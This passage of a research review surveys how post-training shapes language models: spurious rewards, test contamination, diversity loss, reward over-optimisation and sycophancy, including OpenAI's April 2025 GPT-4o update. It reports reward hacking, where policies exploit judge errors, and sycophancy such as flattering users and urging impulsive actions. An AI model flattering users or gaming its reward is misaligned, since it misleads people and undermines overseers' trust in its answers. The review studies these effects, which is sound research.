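The line's starting probability mattered more than the model's size. The largest model never produced the line unless SFT had made it more likely, while a slightly smaller model went from producing it 3.5% of the time to almost 100%.

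The researchers repeated the experiment with one problem from the AIME 2025 competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 10.2% after. A copy that SFT had already raised to 26.6% reached 85.9% after reinforcement learning. So a similar starting probability was enough for the film line (3.5%) but not for the mathematics problem (3.9%). Making a long chain of reasoning reliable may take more practice than making a fixed sentence reliable.

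When another language model gave partial credit for each of five correct intermediate results, the unmodified model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%. That model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts before this training, so the results support a weaker claim than Clay and colleagues' conclusion that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour the starting model has almost no chance of producing. The copy that SFT had lowered to 0% learned some of the intermediate steps with partial credit but never solved the problem. Someone also had to know the solution to write such a reward, so part of what the model learned came from the reward's designer.

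### Rewards that carry no information

If pretraining makes good answers likely enough, the reward may hardly need to depend on whether an answer is correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. One version gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Another rewarded only answers that matched a wrong solution taken from the model's own mistakes.

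On MATH-500, training with correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points. Rewarding wrong solutions raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Rewarding any response that filled in the required answer box raised it by 13.8. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly stayed flat or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong solutions.

#### How a random reward can change a model

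With random rewards, an answer is as likely to score above its group's average as below it, so the updates that raise and lower a token's probability should cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue that they don't quite cancel because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise to 2.4% or fall to 1.6%. A token at 85% can fall only to 68%, but clipping never stops it from rising, because 1.2 times 85% is more than 100%. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely, whether or not they lead to a correct answer.

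This helps a model with good habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote code in 65% of its answers. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random or wrong rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers.

The switch to code can explain only part of the gain from random rewards. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, writing code every time would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 60.9%. That increase of 11.5 points is just over half of the gain.

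#### Memorised problems or familiar tasks

*Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes another explanation, that the test problems were in the pretraining data (contamination). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, reports the main evidence. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

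*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to locate the layers that switch a network from reasoning to recall. But it treats the questions that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to show.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found that random rewards can help even without contamination. They argue that this depends on whether the model already has a high pass@k on the task. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and several kinds of logic puzzle. The Operation puzzles in the table come from KOR-Bench, which is designed to depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. Neither model could complete the text of any of these puzzles from memory.

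| Model and test | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *High pass@k* | | | | |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| *Low pass@k* | | | | |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
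| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Correct rewards raised scores in every row, including by 41 points on SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles that Qwen could hardly solve at first. The other rewards mostly helped where pass@k was already high. However, random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by nearly 9 points, and wrong rewards lowered both models' scores on another set of KOR-Bench puzzles where their pass@k was high. Contamination therefore isn't necessary for the effect, though it may still account for part of the gain on MATH-500.

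*Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, partly because the experiments use different prompts and clipping settings. It also cites a finding that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability.

The training prompts also matter. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, and its mathematics scores rose. When they used 10,000 prompts from ordinary chats instead, one mathematics score hardly changed and another fell. They also trained an OLMo 3 model that had been through SFT. When trained on 10,000 mixed prompts, its scores collapsed on every test after about 400 steps. When trained on 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from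 86% to about 32%, but its general knowledge and instruction following barely declined.

Clay and colleagues attribute both narrow results to the model becoming more certain of its likely answers. This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo, because a model that is right 86% of the time should benefit from favouring its likely answers. Whatever went wrong with OLMo, a higher score on a Qwen model is weak evidence that a new reward works, which is why Shao and colleagues recommend testing rewards on several model families.

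### Starting reinforcement learning early

Developers normally wait until pretraining is finished before they start reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) reports the effects of starting earlier. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of which were high-quality mathematical text. At several points during pretraining, they took a copy of the model and trained it with reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

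After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, it beat SFT on first attempts and matched the combination of the two, even though it gave the model no worked solutions. On the harder MATH problems, it added 5 to 10 points but never caught up with SFT, probably because SFT supplies complete solutions that the model rarely finds by itself.

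The 18% is a favourable figure because, for copies from before 10 billion tokens, the researchers tried four random seeds and reported the best result. The seed sets the chance elements of a training run, and results from these early copies depended heavily on it. Two runs from the same copy could earn nearly identical rewards during training even when only one improved much on the test. A very weak model can apparently learn to score well on its training problems without learning to reason.

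Reinforcement learning without SFT also raised pass@32, but after SFT it lowered pass@32 slightly. The researchers suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving it little to discover. If so, whether reinforcement learning seems to broaden a model's abilities or only sharpen them depends partly on the training just before it.

### Diminishing returns

Additional pretraining brings diminishing returns. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models, mostly with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, through pretraining, midtraining on mathematics, SFT and reinforcement learning. Returns fell sharply after about 80 to 160 pretraining tokens per parameter. For a 1-billion-parameter model after SFT, the most common of 16 answers to a mathematics problem was correct 8% of the time with 20 billion pretraining tokens, 15% with 80 billion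 and 17% with 320 billion. With reinforcement learning, accuracy was several points higher at each of these amounts and levelled off at about the same point.

Shen and colleagues point out that their formula predicts this: the loss falls more slowly as pretraining goes on, so the score after reinforcement learning should rise more slowly too. But the formula can't explain why some of Qi and colleagues' scores on other kinds of reasoning fell after 160 billion tokens, because under the formula a lower loss never lowers the score. One possible reason is that the two groups measured loss on different material. The chess models trained on games and were tested on chess puzzles, whereas the EvoLM models pretrained on general educational web pages. A falling loss on such pages may be a poor guide to a particular skill.

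The EvoLM results on midtraining support this. Without any midtraining on mathematics, the models sometimes did worse after reinforcement learning than after SFT alone, and the gain from reinforcement learning grew as midtraining increased. The threshold Zhang and colleagues found for subject matter in pretraining is consistent with this.

Reinforcement learning also had diminishing returns. Accuracy peaked after 8 to 16 passes through 100,000 problems, but pass@16 was already falling after 4 passes. Models trained with many passes of SFT gained less from reinforcement learning.

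A warning from Qi and colleagues applies to much of this research. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run does worse than a model whose full run used the same number of tokens, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run and the checkpoint has missed that step. On the easiest MATH problems, a model from a full run of 40 billion tokens scored 3.0%, while a checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a longer run scored 1.4%. Shen and colleagues avoided the problem in their mathematics check by training each checkpoint on a final 5 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* describes no such step, so it may underestimate what early reinforcement learning can do.

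### How developers divide their compute

The leading developers do not appear to have published how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in their strongest models. For other models, the public figures are less than 2% for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, about 8% for the Olmo 3 reasoning model's separate post-training, and more than half for Composer 1.5's post-training.

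The chess results suggest that reinforcement learning's share should grow with the total budget, which fits the direction of these figures. But the chess results don't establish what the share should be for a large language model, because the extrapolation stops at 10²¹ FLOPs and GPT-3's pretraining alone took about 300 times as much. Every chess puzzle also has an exact verifier, which many of the tasks people give an assistant lack.

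The figures are not directly comparable either, because Shen and colleagues count arithmetic operations and the Olmo 3 figure is in GPU-hours. During reinforcement learning the model writes answers one token at a time, which usually leaves more of a GPU's capacity idle than pretraining does, so reinforcement learning tends to take a larger share of GPU-hours than of operations. Composer 1.5 is also a specialised coding model, and a developer of a general assistant may have fewer tasks with a reliable reward to use the compute on.

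## Why do fine-tuned models become less varied and less human-like?

Fine-tuned models become less varied because training turns a judge's slight preferences into large changes in probability, and because the example answers in SFT often come from only a few other models. They also become worse at predicting what people do, partly because they are less varied and partly because developers train them to give good answers rather than typical human ones. Much of the variety comes back when a user asks for several answers at once, so fine-tuning seems to suppress the range of answers a model learned in pretraining more than it erases it.

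### Predicting what people do

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models predict human behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each entry is a transcript of one participant's whole session, with the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. In one experiment, participants pressed one key if they thought a string of letters was an English word and another if they didn't. One participant accepted "bloodshed" but rejected "seaplane", so a good model of that person has to allow for mistakes.

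The researchers computed each model's loss, the negative log-probability that pretraining minimises, on each human response. They compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with post-trained versions of the same models, and the base model had the lower loss in almost every pair. They report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average gap was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Even 0.2 is a small effect by the usual convention, but the consistency of the gap is notable.

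The gap has grown with each generation of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people. This trend comes from one company's models, and it doesn't show which change in post-training was responsible.

### How a slight preference removes variety

The sharpening that may explain GPT-4's loss of calibration also makes a model's answers less varied. Suppose people use one phrasing 60% of the time and another 40%, and a base model has learned these proportions. A judge scores the first phrasing 0.2 higher, which means that people prefer it in only 55% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first phrasing by 7.4 and raises its share to about 92%, as in the calibration example. The chance that two randomly drawn answers use different phrasings falls from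 48% to 15%.

Sharpening of this kind makes a model worse at predicting what people write. In the example, the average loss on human responses rises from 0.67 to 1.05 nats, because 40% of people still use the second phrasing. But the model's top guess is still the first phrasing, which is right 60% of the time, as before.

Binz and colleagues tested whether post-trained models differ from base models only in being more deterministic. In experiments with a fixed set of choices, they checked how often each model's most likely response matched the participant's. If determinism were the only difference, post-trained models would have matched at least as often as base models. They matched less often, so post-training must also have changed which responses were most likely.

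GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the KL-regularised objective itself causes mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on a few favoured answers, whichever algorithm optimises it. To prevent this, they rescale the rewards so that the optimal model keeps substantial probability on every group of high-scoring answers. Training against a discriminator that keeps learning, as in RAL and VARL, can also preserve variety.

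#### A preference for the familiar

A judge may prefer one of two equally good phrasings just because it is more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and point to psychological research showing that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as an answer's true quality plus a bonus for being likely under the base model:

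$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, training therefore raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one. Karan and Du achieved the same sharpening through sampling. Sharpening helps in mathematics, but in joke writing it mostly removes the less common jokes. In the example with two phrasings, a bias of α = 0.5 would account for the whole reward gap, since 0.5 × ln(60/40) is about 0.2.

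To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality. These values are based on a rating scale and average log-probabilities per token, so they can't be used directly in the example. They may also overestimate the bias, because a typical answer can be clearer as well as more familiar, and a correctness rating doesn't capture clarity.

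### Which stage removes the variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, compared SFT with RLHF on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. RLHF gave better answers on both the kind of input used in training and new kinds. Its advantage grew most on instructions with several steps, which were furthest from the training data. But when each model summarised the same text 16 times, the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike than the SFT model's. There was no clear difference in diversity for general instructions, perhaps because the study's measures work best on short texts.

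Kirk and colleagues also found that a stronger KL penalty lowered diversity further. The formula for the optimum predicts the opposite, because a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. Imperfect optimisation must therefore also play a part.

That study used the SFT model as its baseline, so it couldn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the base model as the baseline. They followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through post-training and sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how much each stage changed the answers' diversity of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's.

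| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused most of the loss of variety, even though it only trains the model to copy its examples. The Think examples came from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Both had already been post-trained, so Olmo may have copied their reduced variety. The Instruct version started from the Think SFT model and regained some variety when it was trained on examples from more sources, but DPO then removed about the same amount.

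RL-Zero may have stayed varied (93%) because the training changed it so little. On GSM8K, its variants solved 50–61% of problems on the first attempt, close to the base model's 56% and well below Think's 93%.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that SFT does not inherently narrow a model's output. Some models start out more varied than the target text, and SFT can raise or lower a model's diversity to bring it closer to the target's. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, makes answers to open-ended prompts more alike even at a high sampling temperature.

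### Getting the variety back

In Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical joke every time. But a typical list of five jokes contains five different ones, so the same preference for typical answers produces variety when the model is asked for a list.

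They tested Verbalized Sampling on Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from each training stage. On a poem-writing task, the base model scored 45.4% for diversity of meaning. After SFT and DPO, the model scored 10.8% when asked for one poem at a time, which is 24% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, it scored about 30%, or 67% of the base model's score.

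In another test, models asked directly for a US state mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude Sonnet 4 listed states with probabilities, the average probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus (KL divergence 0.12). This suggests that the model still has access to the frequencies it learned, although it could also have guessed them from the states' populations.

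Asking for probabilities may not add much variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities. In human ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues, a plain list of jokes was almost as varied as one with probabilities, but the probabilities helped more for poems.

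Fine-tuned models can still produce much of the variety missing from their single answers when they are asked for several. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse in diversity is in the weights and that changes at inference alone can't fix it, because switching off the Think models' written reasoning didn't restore diversity. They didn't test requests for several answers, so their result is compatible with this one. Training changed what the weights produce by default, but a different request can still bring out more variety.

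#### When prompting fails

With enough fine-tuning towards one viewpoint, a model can lose the ability to answer from another when prompted. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned models to take one side in everyday decisions, for example by always favouring individual choice over the group. At first, the models could still answer from the other side when told to. With more training, they could no longer do this or identify which of two answers matched the other side.

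The researchers then gave the most heavily trained Llama models a little SFT on identifying the answers that matched each side. On new questions, both abilities rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The fast recovery suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the distinction without erasing it. But the SFT questions resembled the test instructions, which may have made the recovery look more complete than it was.

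Prompting has also done little to restore accurate predictions of individual people. When Binz and colleagues added details such as the participant's age, nationality and education to the prompt, the effect was between −0.02 and 0.02. Zhang and colleagues had more success with groups. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, Verbalized Sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants, but a model can match the spread of a group's behaviour without accurately predicting what each person will do.

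### When less variety is better

Users often want the narrower model. On GSM8K, much of the base model's variety consists of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. Lost variety among correct answers made up less than 10% of the total loss on HumanEval, 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This is a clear gain for someone who wants one story, but if a whole class asks for one, the teacher will receive less varied stories.

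A fine-tuned model may also fit several views into one answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked Llama 2 7B controversial questions five times each. The base model usually answered either yes or no, while the chat version more often presented both sides, in answers about 11 times as long. Content found only in the base model's answers was usually unhelpful. Measures of similarity between answers don't capture the range of views within each answer, because a model that gives the same balanced answer every time scores as badly as one that always takes the same side.

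Fine-tuned models are also less human-like partly because they make fewer human errors. People sometimes mistake "seaplane" for a non-word, and a spelling checker that did so as often would be worse. Binz and colleagues found the largest gaps in reasoning, where people rely on shortcuts that lead to mistakes, and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Error can't explain all of the gap in psycholinguistics, because tasks such as free word association have no right answer.

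*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a similar division in 120 pairs of base and post-trained models. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. Post-trained models did better in only 3 of 108 comparisons even when both models were told to predict what a human would do. But post-trained models predicted people's choices better about four times as often as base models in single-round games, and about twice as often in choices between lotteries.

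Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves predictions towards how people ought to behave. This works for simple decisions, where people stay fairly close to the textbook answer, but not once they start to retaliate or return favours. But Binz and colleagues found that base models did better in every area, including economic games and risky choices. The results may differ because the studies used different measures, and correlation penalises overconfident predictions less than loss does.

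Fine-tuning a model to predict human behaviour can make it more human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller version of their dataset. It predicted people's behaviour in new experiments better than its base model did, with an effect of 0.28, twice the size of the average decline from reasoning training. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports similar gains for smaller models. On one set of grammar judgements, this kind of training lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's loss from 1.91 to 1.43, while a model of the same size tuned for general use had a loss of 1.94. A third model, tuned on a different collection of behavioural data, had a loss of 10.37, so training on human behaviour doesn't always help.

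A strong model can still predict people well after post-training. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that leading commercial models were best at predicting individuals, while models tuned on behavioural data did well at matching the spread of responses in a group. Developers rarely release the base versions of those commercial models, so outsiders usually can't check whether those versions would predict people even better.

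## Which behaviours come from the judge's mistakes?

Training that exploits a judge's mistakes produces answers that score well without being good, such as overlong replies and wrong answers that look right. Most open models, however, show some sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even before post-training, which can then raise or lower it. People sometimes prefer sycophantic answers, so a reward model can encourage sycophancy even when it predicts their preferences accurately.

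### Over-optimisation

As a policy moves away from the kind of answers its reward model was trained on, its scores keep rising but its answers eventually get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a particular error in the reward model.

Measuring the effect of a judge's mistakes with human raters would take a great many labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then trained a policy against each proxy, with no KL penalty, and tracked the policy's scores from both judges. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while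 the proxy score kept rising.

The gold score followed a simple law:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, in standard deviations. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The peak is where the derivative, $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, equals zero:

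$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

The gain falls back to zero at $e$ times this distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.4 for $\beta$, the gain peaks at 1.8 standard deviations, 20 nats from the starting policy. If $\beta$ is 0.3 instead, the gain peaks at 3.1 standard deviations, 106 nats from the start. Larger proxies had this kind of advantage because $\beta$ fell as they grew, while $\alpha$ hardly changed.

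Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to the proxy scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. In their runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn this may depend on the training settings.

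They also applied the law to iterated RLHF. If every round starts with a fresh reward model and follows the same curve, $k$ rounds can reach $k$ times the peak gain of one. They expect this to stop holding when the rounds are very short.

#### What later work changed

The 2022 law is a fit to GPT-3 models, and it has no explicit term for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add one. In a simplified model, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

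$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once $K$ passes about $\ln M$, moving further from the starting policy brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak score followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, although $\ln M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Because $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range, collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make a judge safer to optimise against. These experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so they don't replace the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues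 also cite evidence that the same rise and fall occurs in DPO-style training.

Both sets of experiments treat the gold judge as always right. But human labels can be wrong, and a reward model that learns them perfectly will learn their errors too. Sycophancy is the best-studied case.

### How a judge amplifies sycophancy

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to repeat a user's stated views before any RLHF. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that RLHF can also cause sycophancy, because people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimising against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy.

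These findings are compatible, because a judge can amplify a tendency that pretraining supplied. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the effect from the formula for the optimal policy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and each answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}[e^{\,r/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}[e^{\,r/\beta}]}$$

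where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty and the averages are over the starting model's own answers of each type. If agreeing answers all score 0.2 higher than correcting ones and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4. A model that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 76% of the time, but one that agreed 0.1% of the time would still do so in only 0.7% of its answers.

To measure how often real judges score agreement above correction, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, so a judge's overall effect depends on what users ask about.

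The evidence from human preference data is also mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers in three collections were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

### Sycophancy at each stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. They used three tests:

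- SycEval challenges a model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions and counts how often it switches to a wrong one.
- The opinion test, from Perez and colleagues, describes a user's views and asks the model to choose between two positions. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT checks advice for excessive validation, vague guidance and acceptance of the user's assumptions.

The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses. The last column includes a further stage of RLVR for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

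| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
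| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after SFT. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause.

That conclusion holds for these models, but much of their SFT data came from stronger assistants that had been through preference tuning, so a judge may have shaped the examples. All three models were also preference-tuned with DPO or a closely related method, so the results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning against a reward model. Shapira and colleagues found more sycophancy in a model trained that way than in its SFT version.

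The base models' high SycEval scores may also overstate their sycophancy, because a weak model can change its answer without any pressure. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) controlled for this. They gave models a short moral story, such as one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and wrote the model's first verdict themselves. The user then disagreed, questioned the verdict or made a neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B abandoned the supplied verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark.

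Huang and Cai therefore counted only the extra changes that pressure caused. Across 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, models usually began yielding to pressure before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points before midtraining and by 59 points after 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the data began to include instructions. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed small until SFT. The effect typically changed by 11 points, up or down, between the base model and the finished assistant.

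Post-training had more influence on which questions a model yielded on. For Tülu 3 8B, using the preference-tuned checkpoint's responses to pressure to predict the final model's responses removed 85% of the remaining error. Using the responses of a different assistant built on the same base model removed only 19%. Two assistants can therefore have the same average sycophancy but yield on different questions.

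#### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a larger effect of preference tuning in OLMo 3 7B. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues also saw an increase at this stage, but it was only 3.3 points on their own test of changed answers.

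The DPO data contained no obvious examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the preferred answers agreed with users about as often as the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred in 10.6% of cases.

The sycophancy seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was sycophantic, giving in to challenges, 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 runs with other pairs of models, the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

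DPO's implicit reward explains how this can happen. When a larger model writes all the preferred answers and a smaller one writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to an answer. An ideal discriminator between the models would use the same ratio. Training therefore favours whatever distinguishes the larger model's answers, including habits that nobody meant to reward. Removing 60,000 suspect examples didn't help, because the signal was spread thinly across the data.

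### The GPT-4o update

A change to the reward made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

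OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

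This is good evidence that changing the rewards can quickly change how sycophantic a model is. OpenAI changed several things together, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. If users gave more thumbs-ups to flattering answers, even a judge that predicted those ratings perfectly would have rewarded flattery, so the sycophancy may not have come from the judge's mistakes.

### Wrong answers that look right

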